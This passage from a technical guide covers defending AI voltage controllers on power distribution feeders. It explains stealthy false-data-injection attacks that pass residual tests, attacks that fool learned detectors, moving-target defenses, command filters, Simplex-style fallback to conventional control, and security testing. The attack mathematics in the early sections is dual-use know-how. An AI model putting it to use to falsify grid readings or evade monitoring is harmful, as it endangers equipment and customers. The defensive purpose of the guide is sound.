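where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain. If its size exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data.

A line with two meters is enough to show how this works and how it fails. Let x be the voltage drop in volts over one mile of line, with all the load at the far end. One meter measures the drop over the first mile and the other measures it over two miles, so H = (1, 2). If the meters are equally accurate, the estimate is

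x̂ = (z₁ + 2z₂) / 5

The true drop is 1 volt per mile, and for simplicity the meters have no error.

| Readings | Estimate | Residual | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: (1, 2) | 1.00 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.2 added to the second reading: (1, 2.2) | 1.08 | (−0.08, 0.04) | about 0.09 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 added: (1.1, 2.2) | 1.10 | (0, 0) | 0 |

If engineers expect meter errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, a residual threshold of 0.039 would give false alarms 5% of the time. Changing only the second reading pushes the residual above this threshold, but changing both readings in the right proportion shifts the estimate further without changing the residual. This holds even when the meters have ordinary errors. For example, readings of (1.02, 1.99) have a residual of (0.02, −0.01), and the attack changes them to (1.12, 2.19), which have the same residual.

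The test also cannot show which reading is false here. When the attacker changes only the second reading, the larger residual appears at the first meter, whose reading is unaltered. Identifying the false reading requires more spare meters.

With a check every 60 seconds, a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 72 false alarms a day on each feeder. Raising the threshold to 0.066 would cut that to one or two, but would also let larger errors through.

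### Why the residual does not change

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same attack works on a network of any size. The attacker picks an error c in the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

x̂ₐ = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

rₐ = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

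In the two-meter example, c is 0.1. The false readings fit a state the network could really be in, so no threshold would separate them from true ones.

The attacker must know H, which changes whenever crews switch lines in or out, and must control the right meters. Liu and colleagues simulated a 300-bus transmission grid with 1,122 meters, using a simplified, linear model. In most cases, an attacker who controlled ten meters could shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount. They noted that experienced operators may notice something odd before acting on a false estimate, but a closed-loop AI controller acts without that review.

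An attacker who controls too few meters for a perfect attack can still exploit the error that the test tolerates. Adding 0.087 to the second reading alone keeps the residual just under 0.039 and shifts the estimate by 0.035.

The same mathematics shows which meters to protect first. If the utility can calculate the whole state from meters that the attacker cannot alter, a hidden attack is impossible, because any nonzero c would have to change at least one of those meters' readings. In the two-meter example, protecting either meter is enough.

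Another problem is that distribution feeders often have few meters. If the number of readings equals the number of unknowns, some state fits any set of readings exactly, so the residual is always zero. Utilities often fill the gaps with typical customer loads, but these are so uncertain that they add little to the test.

### An attacker who has only past readings

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, found that past readings can give an outsider enough information to carry out this attack without detailed knowledge of the lines. They simulated six grids of 14 to 200 buses and trained a neural network on 1,440 sets of readings from each. They built the general equations of power flow into the neural network but gave it none of the line values. It then produced false readings close to what a real state of the grid would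 give.

The standard residual test and a learned detector were both set to accept about 95% of true readings. In one series of tests, they also accepted 95.1% and 96.9% of false readings, respectively. When the shift in the false readings was three times as large, they still accepted 92.4% and 94.6%, so both were little better than chance at telling false readings from true ones.

The researchers designed the attack to pass residual tests, so in effect the attacker knew of the defense. The attack worked less well when the attacker had fewer past readings. On the 14-bus network, its success also fell sharply when the attacker could alter only a few meters. The detectors judged each set of readings separately, so a rate check might still catch the start of the false shift. Even so, a utility should treat its stored readings, including copies held by analytics vendors, as sensitive.

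### Learned anomaly detectors

A learned anomaly detector trains on past readings and flags unusual patterns. It can find combinations that no engineer wrote a rule for, such as a summer voltage pattern in January. It is weak against false data that look normal, and an attacker can design readings to fool it.

*Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors against such readings on four simulated networks of 14 to 300 buses. An ordinary neural network caught 30% to 40% of them. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to between 59% and 64%. The researchers then padded each input with random values drawn from the normal range of the less important readings, and the detector caught 92% to 96%.

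Padding the inputs with plain zeros did about as well, at 93% to 95%, so the randomness may not have been what helped. The attacker knew the model and its training data but not the padding. The researchers did not test the defense against attackers who adapt to it, leaving that for future work.

An attacker who can keep studying the detector is much harder to stop. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) gave an attacker continuing access to four kinds of fixed detector, including two trained on examples of attacks. None of the four caught any of the false readings. An attacker with similar access to a voltage-control policy can look for small errors that mislead the policy, so a reading that passes every check may still be harmful.

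### Moving-target defense

A moving-target defense changes the grid or the measurement system from time to time so that the attacker's model of it becomes outdated. In the two-meter example, suppose the utility alters the second mile of line so that the second meter should read 2.4 times x instead of twice x. The true readings are now (1, 2.4). An attacker with the old model still adds (0.1, 0.2), which gives (1.1, 2.6). The estimate becomes 1.086, and the residual is about 0.015.

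The attack now leaves a trace, but it is still below the alarm threshold of 0.039. An attack three times as large would leave a trace of about 0.046 and trigger the alarm. The defense therefore works best when the attack or the change to the grid is large.

On transmission lines, utilities can make such changes with D-FACTS devices, which adjust a line's reactance. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor combined these changes with a pool of ten detectors, which voted on each set of readings and which the utility would replace regularly. In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained a model to propose different sets of line changes, so that operators don't have to repeat the same one. In *Quantum-Assisted D-FACTS Scheduling for Moving Target Defense under Switching Limits*, Wu, Liu and Liu (2026) looked for schedules that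 keep as few devices active as possible while limiting how often they switch on or off.

In *ROAM*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026) shuffled the identities of high-speed sensors without changing the lines, so an attacker who tries to alter one sensor's reading alters another's instead. All four studies used simulated grids, and Haider and colleagues also ran theirs on real-time test hardware.

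| Study | What the attacker knew | Attacks detected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor | The old line settings and old detector | Over 99% | Generation cost up 0.1%; about 26 minutes to prepare the detectors |
| Xiao and Weng | The old line settings | 98.5%, with 5% false alarms | About $1,700 an hour in generation; 0.6 seconds to compute a plan |
| Wu and colleagues | The normal line settings, but not which devices were active | About 13% for the hardest attack, with about 5% false alarms | Three devices active in each of three periods, with four on-off changes between periods |
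| Haider and colleagues | The defender's latest choices, but not the secret key | Over 92% | Under 18 milliseconds per shuffle on average; no protection for about 2.6% of each three-second cycle |

The gap between 98.5% and 13% is probably due more to the test conditions than to the quality of the methods. Xiao and Weng allowed line reactance to change by up to 50% and averaged their results over many attacks. Wu and colleagues allowed reactance changes of less than 13%, used an attack that barely changed the voltage at one target bus, and reported the worst case. A buyer should ask how large an attack the vendor tested and how much the grid settings changed.

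An attacker who keeps learning can catch up with the changes. When Xiao and Weng let the attacker retrain on new readings, detection fell as the readings accumulated, though more slowly when operators chose at random among five good plans than when they always used the best one. Wu and colleagues did not test an attacker who keeps learning. If the identity-shuffling system shuffled only a few sensors, a stolen key could leave the utility worse off than with no defense.

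None of the three studies that change line settings measured equipment wear, and few distribution feeders have D-FACTS devices. A utility could instead move a tap by one step at an unpredictable time and check that every meter downstream rises by about 0.00625 p.u. This would expose replayed readings, but not a constant error added to true ones. Moving the tap up and back once an hour would take 48 movements a day, more than twice the limit of 20 used earlier. Inverters can make similar test changes without mechanical wear, although the effect on voltage may be too small to measure reliably.

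### What the AI should receive when a reading fails

Replacing a rejected reading with zero is dangerous because the policy may treat the zero as a real voltage and raise the tap. Repeating the last good value without marking it as a repeat is not much better, since the policy cannot take its age into account. Each value sent to the AI should instead have a label that shows whether it is measured or estimated, how uncertain it is and how old it is. Developers must also train the policy on labeled substitutes, or it will first receive them during an attack.

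A good substitute is an estimate from the remaining meters, and its uncertainty should be larger because there is less information. In the two-meter example, the standard error is 0.009 with both meters and 0.020 with only the first. The controller should act only if the action is safe for every likely value. If the substitute is 1.030 ± 0.010 p.u., the voltage is at most 1.040, and one tap step up would bring it to about 1.046, which is allowed. If the substitute is 1.030 ± 0.020, the same step could bring the voltage to 1.056, so the controller must not take it.

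The stated uncertainty covers ordinary error but not an attack on the meters that supply the substitute value. It is safer to use meters that do not share a key, a communications link or a gateway with the rejected meter.

The software can also give a reading less weight instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for how often the detector gives false alarms and misses attacks. Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate on clean data, but the rate of missed attacks is harder to estimate without realistic examples, so they should assume a pessimistic figure for it.

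The DynaTrust-VVC simulations show that substitute values can help or do harm. When a controller rated its own voltage reading untrustworthy, it estimated the voltage by adjusting the last trusted value for changes in power. If too few neighbors were trustworthy, it kept its last trusted command. Compared with no defense, the method reduced a combined measure of voltage and reactive-power error by 26% when one meter read too low, but by only 3% in an attack on three meters. When the attacker replayed old readings, the defense increased the error by 24%.

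In some situations no substitute is good enough, and the AI should receive a signal to stop. The rules below are illustrative.

| What the checks find | What the AI receives |
|---|---|
| One meter fails, and independent meters give its value to within 0.010 p.u. | The estimate, labeled as a substitute |
| The likely range is so wide that the voltage could be too high or too low | A signal to stop |
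| Several meters on the same communications link fail together | A signal to stop |
| The residual test fails, but the software cannot identify the bad meter | The readings, marked as suspect, with no new commands allowed; a signal to stop after three failures in a row |
| The newest readings are more than three minutes old | A signal to stop |

Waiting for three failures in a row prevents most of the 72 daily false alarms from stopping the AI, provided the errors don't persist from one reading to the next. The DMS must also receive the stop signal and refuse further proposals from the AI, because an intruder who controls the AI could make it ignore the signal. The control that takes over should not depend on the readings the utility has just rejected.

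## Limiting commands and falling back to conventional control

Measurement checks miss some false readings, and a policy can produce bad commands even when every reading is correct. A conventional software filter must therefore check each command before it reaches the equipment, and another form of control must be ready for when the AI stops. The command filter runs in the DMS, where the AI cannot access it, and checks the proposals that the DMS collects from the broker.

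### The closest acceptable command

The simplest filter rejects any command that would break a limit. This is safe but wasteful, because a feeder that needed half of the proposed change then gets none of it. A better filter looks for the acceptable command closest to the AI's proposal. It chooses u to

minimize ‖u − u_AI‖²

subject to three conditions:

V_min ≤ V₀ + Su ≤ V_max

p_min ≤ p + u ≤ p_max

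|u| ≤ r

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u | The changes the filter will allow, one for each device |
| u_AI | The changes the AI proposes |
| V₀ | The present voltage at each monitored point, from readings or state estimation |
| S | The sensitivity: how far a one-unit change at each device moves the voltage at each point |
| V_min, V_max | The allowed voltage range, here 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. |
| p, p_min, p_max | Each device's present setting and the ends of its range |
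| r | The largest change each device may make in one step |

The first line adds up the squared differences between the allowed and proposed changes. Engineers give each device a weight in that sum because one tap step and one MVAr (a million volt-amperes of reactive power) are not comparable.

For example, a feeder might be at 1.03 p.u., with each added MVAr raising the voltage by 0.02 p.u. The AI proposes adding 2 MVAr, which would bring the voltage to 1.07 p.u. If the device and rate limits allow it, the filter cuts the command to 1 MVAr, and the voltage rises only to 1.05 p.u.

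Engineers can calculate S from a model of the network. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, Akter and Nazaripouya (2026) use a simulator to set a battery's reactive power slightly above its starting value, then the same amount below it, and divide the difference in voltage by the difference in reactive power. If the voltage is 1.032 with 0.1 MVAr more and 1.028 with 0.1 MVAr less, S is 0.004 / 0.2, or 0.02 per MVAr.

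A utility with a poor network model can fit S to past readings instead. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou, 2025) does this for batteries and buildings whose owners do not know the layout of the local network. It keeps the fitted model linear so that the search will always find the closest command. But anyone who can alter the past readings can alter S.

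Taps and capacitor banks move in whole steps, so the filter has to try combinations. Because it adds up their effects, it would catch the earlier attack from the AI zone, which brought the voltage to 1.0625. It could drop the capacitor command, which leaves the voltage at 1.0425, or the tap command, which leaves it at exactly 1.05. Which option counts as closer depends on the weights.

Developers should also decide in advance what the filter does when no command meets all the conditions, for example when the voltage is already 1.09 and the devices can lower it by only 0.02 in one step. The filter should then accept commands that reduce the problem, block those that worsen it and raise an alarm.

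In the other case, the AI proposes no change while V₀ is 0.94. Taken literally, the formula makes the filter add reactive power to reach 0.95. The filter is then acting as a controller, and a false low reading could make it raise the voltage without any request from the AI. A filter that may only reduce or reject commands avoids this, but it cannot raise the voltage on a feeder where it really is low. The low-voltage alarm and the fallback should handle that.

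### When the prediction is wrong

If V₀ and S are correct, no accepted command can by itself push a monitored voltage out of range. If they are not, the difference between the true voltage and the filter's prediction is

(V_true − V₀) + (S_true − S)u

The second part shrinks if the command is small. The first does not, and an attacker who falsifies readings controls it.

Suppose the filter uses an S of 0.0133 per MVAr when the true value is 0.02, the same proportional error as the outdated reactance in the earlier simulator example. At a voltage of 1.03, the filter allows 1.5 MVAr because it predicts that the voltage will rise to 1.05, but the voltage actually rises to 1.06.

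S also changes with load and whenever crews switch part of the feeder to another supply, so the DMS should recalculate it after every switching operation. *Data-Driven Successive Linearization for Optimal Voltage Control* (2026) proposes repeatedly updating the linear approximation from data. Running a full power-flow calculation for each proposal instead removes the approximation error but still relies on the network model.

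A safety margin can cover ordinary errors but not a determined attack. If V₀ may be wrong by 0.005 and a wrong S could add another 0.005, the filter can use limits of 0.96 and 1.04 instead of 0.95 and 1.05. But to tolerate a reading that an attacker has made 0.07 too low or too high, the filter would need a ceiling of 0.98 and a floor of 1.02, and no voltage satisfies both.

### A false reading and a rate limit

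Now suppose the true voltage is 1.03 and an attacker makes it read 0.96. The AI aims for 1.00, so it proposes 2 MVAr. The filter predicts 0.96 + 0.04 = 1.00 and approves the command. The true voltage reaches 1.07, or about 128 volts on a 120-volt service.

A rate limit of 0.5 MVAr per step slows this down. The table assumes the attacker keeps the reading 0.07 below the true voltage.

| Step | Total reactive power added (MVAr) | True voltage | False reading |
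|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.5 | **1.06** | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.0 | **1.07** | 1.00 |

If the steps are five minutes apart, the utility has ten minutes between the first wrong command and the one that exceeds the limit, enough for about ten rounds of measurement checks. If the false readings pass those checks, the voltage still reaches 1.07, but 15 minutes after the first step instead of immediately. An attacker who freezes the reading at 0.96 does more damage, because the reading never reaches the AI's target and the AI keeps adding reactive power until the equipment reaches its maximum output.

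Rate limits also slow the response to a real voltage drop. A feeder whose voltage has fallen to 0.92 needs 1.5 MVAr to get back to 0.95, which takes three steps. Allowing larger steps when the voltage reads very low would remove the delay, but it would also let an attacker trigger a larger step by sending a more extreme false reading.

As with taps, limiting the total change since an operator last approved the settings works better. A total limit of 1 MVAr stops the voltage in this attack at 1.05. The utility still needs a voltage ceiling based on a measurement that does not pass through the DMS. Many regulator controllers have a voltage limiter, which prevents the tap from being raised when the controller's own sensor reads too high. Inverters also measure their own terminal voltage. A limiter set at 1.05 would block the third step regardless of the DMS's voltage estimate.

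### Safety learned in training

Developers can also try to train the policy to avoid bad commands. The training score already subtracts points for voltages out of range, but the size of this penalty is hard to choose. Akter and Nazaripouya point out that a small penalty leaves violations in place, because the policy can score higher by reducing power losses, while a very large one makes the policy too cautious to explore.

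Safe reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with an explicit limit. A common version is

maximize J_r subject to J_c ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost of voltage violations and d is the amount the developer will tolerate. During training, the software raises the penalty when violations exceed d and lowers it when they do not, so nobody has to guess the right value. But J_c is an average. Mylonas and colleagues note that methods of this kind cannot guarantee that the limits hold at all times.

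Akter and Nazaripouya combined an adjustable penalty with a correction step on a simulated 13-node feeder. Before each training action takes effect, a power-flow program calculates the voltages it would produce. If any is out of range, the software tries both positions of a capacitor bank, then changes the batteries' reactive power, and finally their real power. Akter and Nazaripouya call this human guidance, although software imitates the operator. The policy learns from the corrected actions, and the method produced less severe violations and lower losses than the alternatives tested. A policy trained this way may depend on the corrections, so a utility should also test it with them switched off.

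Published results show fewer voltage violations, but not zero. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) used a language model to suggest better switching actions while a policy trained on simulated grids. The voltage violation ratio fell by about 70% to 90% in every month, to below 0.005. If the ratio were the share of time one feeder spent out of range, 0.005 would equal about 44 hours a year, well over the 12 hours in the earlier release checklist.

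Caution can also make a controller less effective. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark of simulated grids, the best learned policies cut line losses by 3.8% compared with no control. A constrained version of the same kind of policy used batteries and solar inverters less aggressively. Under conditions similar to those in training, every method had few or no voltage violations, so the constraint had little to improve.

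Safer training is worthwhile because it leaves the filter less to correct. It does not replace the filter, because the policy learned only in a simulator, while the filter acts on each real command.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex design does not change the AI's commands until there is danger, and then it takes control away from the AI. It has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but nobody has proved safe, a simple baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them.

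The switch must happen while the baseline controller can still keep the voltage in range. Suppose one AI command can raise the voltage by 0.01 and changes in load can add another 0.005 before the next check. The decision module must then switch to the baseline controller whenever the voltage is above 1.035, because by the next check it could exceed 1.05. Setting the threshold too low gives up much of the AI's benefit.

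*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) mathematically derives the conditions for switching between the advanced and baseline controllers. It uses a barrier certificate, a function that identifies the states from which the baseline controller provably keeps the system safe. The researchers tested the design on a small local grid in an industry-standard real-time simulator, with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning as the advanced controller. The switching conditions were not overly conservative, and the grid stayed safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network.

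A baseline controller is hard to prove safe in advance when it controls a whole feeder with many devices. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. Its case studies were groups of robots and F-16 aircraft, so a utility would have to confirm that the checks run fast enough on a feeder.

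A utility can use both designs, with the filter correcting occasional bad commands and a Simplex switch taking over if they persist. Both designs need an accurate reading. In the example above, a decision module that receives a reading of 0.96 will not intervene while the real voltage climbs to 1.07, so the module needs at least one sensor that the AI does not use.

### What each function should do when the AI stops

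CISA tells owners to ensure that any AI-enabled process can revert to traditional automation or manual control. It also tells them to update their existing safety procedures to cover AI failures and ways to bypass the AI. The right response differs by function, and the table gives illustrative settings.

| Function | First response | If the AI stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter reactive power | Return to the local curve over two minutes | Stay on the curve |
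| Tap changer | Hold the last setting for up to 15 minutes | Local regulator controller with a fixed voltage target |
| Capacitor bank | Hold the last setting for up to 15 minutes | Local voltage control or a time schedule |
| Load forecast in the DMS | Use a conventional forecast | The same |
| Outage classifier for dispatchers | Show the calls, breaker status and meter messages without the AI's ranking | The dispatcher decides |
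| Outage classifier that feeds FLISR | Block any automatic switching that uses its output | An operator approves each switching step |

Holding the last setting is safe only while conditions stay much the same. A capacitor bank that supports the voltage at dinner time can push it above the limit at 3 a.m., when demand is low. Engineers can estimate how soon the voltage could reach its limit by dividing the remaining margin by the fastest normal rate of change, then set a shorter holding time. With a margin of 0.01 p.u. and a voltage that can drift by 0.02 p.u. an hour, the voltage could reach the limit in 30 minutes, so 15 minutes is a sensible maximum. If the readings suggest that the last setting resulted from an attack, the utility should skip the hold.

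Inverters have a better option in the local curves defined by IEEE 1547, the standard that North American utilities commonly use for connecting solar panels and batteries. In one of the default curves, the inverter neither absorbs nor supplies reactive power when the voltage is between 0.98 and 1.02 p.u. Above 1.02 it absorbs increasing amounts, up to 44% of its rating at 1.08, and below 0.98 it does the reverse, supplying reactive power.

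In the false-reading example, suppose the 2 MVAr came from inverters with a total rating of 5 MVA. When they return to this curve, they switch from supplying reactive power to absorbing about 0.2 MVAr, and the voltage settles near 1.026. The false reading has no effect because the inverters do not use it. The curve has to be stored in the inverter, under an account the AI cannot use, or an attacker could change the curve before triggering the fallback.

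Falling back to conventional control reduces efficiency only slightly. In the *PowerZooJax* simulations, the network lost 0.1974 MW with the best learned policies and 0.2031 MW with local voltage curves, a difference of 5.7 kW, or about 137 kWh a day. The comparison covers only familiar conditions, but it suggests that a utility should not hesitate for long before falling back.

Automatic switching needs the opposite treatment because a switch that might energize a fallen wire has no harmless default. If the AI stops halfway through a FLISR sequence, the system should leave the switches where they are and hand control to an operator. Undoing the completed steps could put voltage back on the damaged section, which would be worse than making customers wait longer for power. Conventional FLISR can continue if it uses its own sensors and nobody has reason to doubt them.

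The choice of fallback also depends on the cause of the failure. If the AI server has crashed but the readings are sound, the DMS can run its conventional volt/VAR program. If the readings are in doubt, control should go straight to the local controllers, which have their own sensors.

### Triggers and timeouts

CISA advises owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety. It leaves the choice of thresholds to owners, so the values below are illustrative.

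| Trigger | Threshold for fallback |
|---|---|
| Measurement checks | Any stop signal |
| Silence from the AI | No valid message for five minutes |
| Command filter | More than five corrected proposals in an hour |
| Response of the feeder | Voltage change differs from the prediction by more than 0.005 p.u., twice in a row |
| Independent meter | Outside 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. for two minutes |
| Operator | One action, with no reason required |

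The policy must send a message in every cycle, even if it proposes no change. Otherwise, when no message arrives, the DMS cannot tell whether the policy has failed or has no change to propose.

Operators can easily overlook how often the filter corrects the policy's proposals. Even if the filter handles each one properly, frequent corrections probably mean that the policy has met conditions it was not trained for or that someone has tampered with it. The feeder's response can also expose a wrong S before the error becomes dangerous. If 0.5 MVAr should raise the voltage by 0.01 but raises it by 0.016 twice in a row, the model of the feeder is probably out of date.

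Triggers that are too sensitive cause false fallbacks. If errors are independent, even the earlier rule of three failed residual tests in a row would stop the AI by chance about once every six days on each feeder. A utility with 200 feeders would get about 34 false fallbacks a day, and an operator investigating each one would have a new case every 42 minutes. The utility should either raise the test's threshold or let the AI return automatically after a fallback triggered by this rule.

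An attacker can also cause fallbacks by jamming a link or sending absurd readings. The utility cannot prevent this entirely, so it should choose a fallback it would accept for weeks. Conventional control that keeps the feeder in range for all but 15 hours a year meets that test.

### Changing over smoothly, and changing back

A careless handover can disturb the voltage more than the fault that caused it. If inverters supplying 1 MVAr drop to zero at once, the example feeder loses 0.02 p.u. in seconds, while a regulator typically waits half a minute or more before it moves. Several steps prevent this:

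- The fallback controller follows the actual device positions while it is on standby, so its first command starts from the present setting.
- Inverters move to their curves gradually.
- Regulators act next, starting with the one nearest the substation, and capacitor banks last.
- Sites that share a communications link wait for different, randomly chosen delays before they change.

Without the random delays, a large fleet that lost one shared link would change its output all at once.

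Control can also switch back and forth between the AI and the fallback, adding wear to the tap changers each time. This happens when the AI pushes the voltage to a limit, the fallback corrects it, and the AI immediately resumes and pushes it there again. The original Simplex design avoids this crudely, by having the baseline controller keep control forever once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains this behavior and proposes a design that lets the AI return and also retrains it while the system runs. A utility should let the AI return but not retrain it in service, because retraining replaces the signed and tested model with one that nobody has checked.

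It is reasonable to make the conditions for returning control to the AI stricter than those for taking it away. For example, conventional control might take over when the voltage leaves the range of 0.95 to 1.05 per unit, and the AI might regain control only after the voltage has stayed between 0.96 and 1.04 for 30 minutes with every measurement check passing. After the AI has regained control automatically twice in a day, an operator must approve the next return. If the AI lost control because of a suspected attack or an operator's decision, it should never regain control automatically.

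### When communications fail

A control center cannot use a failed link to tell a device to fall back. Each regulator, capacitor and inverter controller therefore needs its own timer, which restarts whenever a valid message arrives from the DMS. When the timer runs out, the device returns to local control. Many devices already have this feature, but someone has to switch it on and set it.

The DMS's timer must be shorter than the devices' timers. If the AI stops communicating, the DMS takes over after five minutes, and its messages keep the devices under central control. If the DMS or its link also fails, the devices switch to local control after 15 minutes. If the values were reversed, every device would switch to local control before the DMS took over.

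A partial failure is harder to handle than a complete one. If the link to half of a feeder's inverters fails, those inverters could return to their local curves while the AI continues to control the rest. The AI could then raise the voltage, the local inverters absorb reactive power to lower it, and the AI raise it again. The DMS should report to the AI which devices it can no longer control, and the policy must have been trained with some devices missing. If more than a set share of devices are missing, the whole feeder should fall back to conventional control.

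### Whether people can take over

Manual operation is the last resort in most plans, but one widely repeated figure suggests that few organizations could sustain it for long. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that 15% of survey respondents could "fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours". It cites a November 17 report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, which took the figure from a survey by the SANS Institute, a company that sells cybersecurity training and certification.

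For its *2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (ICS means industrial control systems), SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralized control. Fifteen percent said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of this question.

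The figure is genuine, but the other 85% would not necessarily fail. Of the 60% who gave a definite answer, one in four said they were fully capable. The 40% who did not know may be the more worrying result. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) adds that seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and that only 29% of organizations test their resilience plans at least once a year. Most of the answers are therefore opinions about something the organization has not tried recently. The survey covers plants and pipelines as well as power grids, and neither account gives a separate figure for utilities.

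In a separate SANS survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue through an attack. This does not necessarily contradict the practitioners, because the executives were considering an attack on office IT, not the loss of central control. Hinton also notes that SANS does not say how many of them answered. An earlier SANS survey found that 56% of organizations had a documented plan, tested in exercises, for reduced or manual operation. That figure is not directly comparable with the 15%, because having a plan is a much lower bar than lasting two days on it.

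The survey question also describes something worse than losing an AI controller. If only the AI fails, SCADA still works and the conventional volt/VAR program can take over, with an operator watching it. If SCADA fails too, the local controllers keep adjusting taps and capacitors on their own. Crews would have to make those adjustments by hand only if the local controllers also failed, and doing so would hardly be possible. A utility with 200 feeders and four devices on each would need 800 site visits a day to adjust each device once. At ten visits per shift, that would take 80 crews. The realistic fallback for voltage is therefore local automation, with crews kept for the feeders where it fails.

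People are a better fallback for outage detection. Dispatchers located faults from customers' calls and maps long before smart meters, and they can do so again, but slowly. This is hardest in a major storm, when the AI would help most. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) notes that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms. Manual switching also takes longer, since crews may have to patrol the line and operate the switches themselves.

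Skills fade if nobody uses them. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe critical control-room tasks so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career but must still be able to. They also say operators will accept a new tool only if they can take manual control. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as separate voltage readings. Very few people may have the necessary knowledge. In the 2026 SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

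Exercises are the obvious remedy, but according to Zorz, the executives said that theirs required plant managers and frontline operators in only 58% of cases, compared with 83% for office IT security staff. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that SANS recommends testing at least once a year with the operators who would run manual mode. Among organizations that test yearly and have fully built control systems into their recovery plans, 46% expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are estimates, and well-run organizations may simply be more likely both to prepare this way and to recover quickly.

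A utility can first test conventional control on one feeder on a mild day, with the AI turned off for a full shift. It records how many hours the voltage was out of range, how many times the taps moved and how often an operator had to step in. A later exercise should cut the link to the substation, run through the night and include a change of shift, so that the second crew has to work from the first crew's notes.

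## Testing the software, devices and network connections

The broker, command filter and fallback protect the grid only if they work as designed and no forgotten connection bypasses them. A vulnerability assessment checks the software, devices and network connections around the model for weaknesses. Staged tests then show whether the parts work together, starting in simulation and ending on a real feeder.

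### What to assess

The assessment starts with a written scope, which names the machines the testers may access, the hours they may work and the person who can stop the test. For a voltage controller, the scope should run from the server that exports readings to the regulators that receive commands. It should also include the vendor's support link and shared services such as the clock. If the broker's clock runs four minutes fast, every reading will seem too old and the broker will reject every proposal.

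Testers then compare the utility's equipment list with what is on the network. The list should record every connection on each device, including those used only for administration. In Poland, the attackers got in through a second connection on a cellular router, which a plain list of devices would not have shown.

| Part | What testers check | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Firewall rules, broker limits and device settings against the approved versions | A regulator's fallback timer is off |
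| Software flaws | Component versions against public lists of known flaws | The broker uses a library with a known flaw |
| Accounts | What each account can change, and who has its password | The DMS account for AI proposals can also open breakers |
| Exposed services | Every program that accepts network connections, and the reason for it | A file-sharing service is still running after installation |
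| Update path | Every point where someone could replace a file on its way to the controller | The controller accepts an old release with a known flaw |

The last finding is easy to miss because the old release has a valid signature. The controller should refuse any release older than the one it is running unless an authorized person approves the downgrade.

The broker is probably software that a utility or vendor wrote for one project, so public lists of flaws won't cover it. Someone other than its author should review the code. Testers should also send large numbers of malformed messages to a copy of the broker to see whether it crashes or accepts one. For purchased products, CISA suggests asking for proof that the vendor does regular security audits, and finding out which operating systems and protocols its tests covered.

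### Whether the network separation works as drawn

A network diagram shows what the designers intended. To find out what they built, testers try to connect from each zone to every other zone. With five zones (office, AI, broker, OT and vendor support), there are 5 × 4 = 20 directions to try. In the voltage-control design, only four should work:

- OT to AI, through the one-way gateway
- AI to broker, for proposals
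- OT to broker, when the DMS collects them
- vendor support to AI, through a jump host

The other 16 attempts should fail, and so should any attempt to send data back through the gateway. Testers can use a laptop in the OT zone as the target, so that no test message reaches a controller. They should also check whether two zones share a physical server, because a flaw in the software that divides the server could connect the zones.

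These checks do not cover an attacker who starts by deceiving an employee. The security company Mandiant tested that route for an organization that controls smart meters. Its testers sent forged emails to get into the office network and exploited weaknesses in people, procedures and technology. Starting from the public internet, they eventually achieved their agreed objectives in the operational technology (OT) environment. Many outage detectors rely mainly on meter data, so a utility that uses such a detector should include the meter control system in this kind of test.

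### Why a scan can stop a controller

An active scan sends messages to devices to see which respond. This rarely does harm on an office network, but *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005) describes three cases in which tests disrupted physical equipment. During one scan that only checked which devices were present, a robotic arm about nine feet long swung through 180 degrees. A similar scan at a chip factory froze a control system and destroyed $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into its SCADA system and locked it up, so the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

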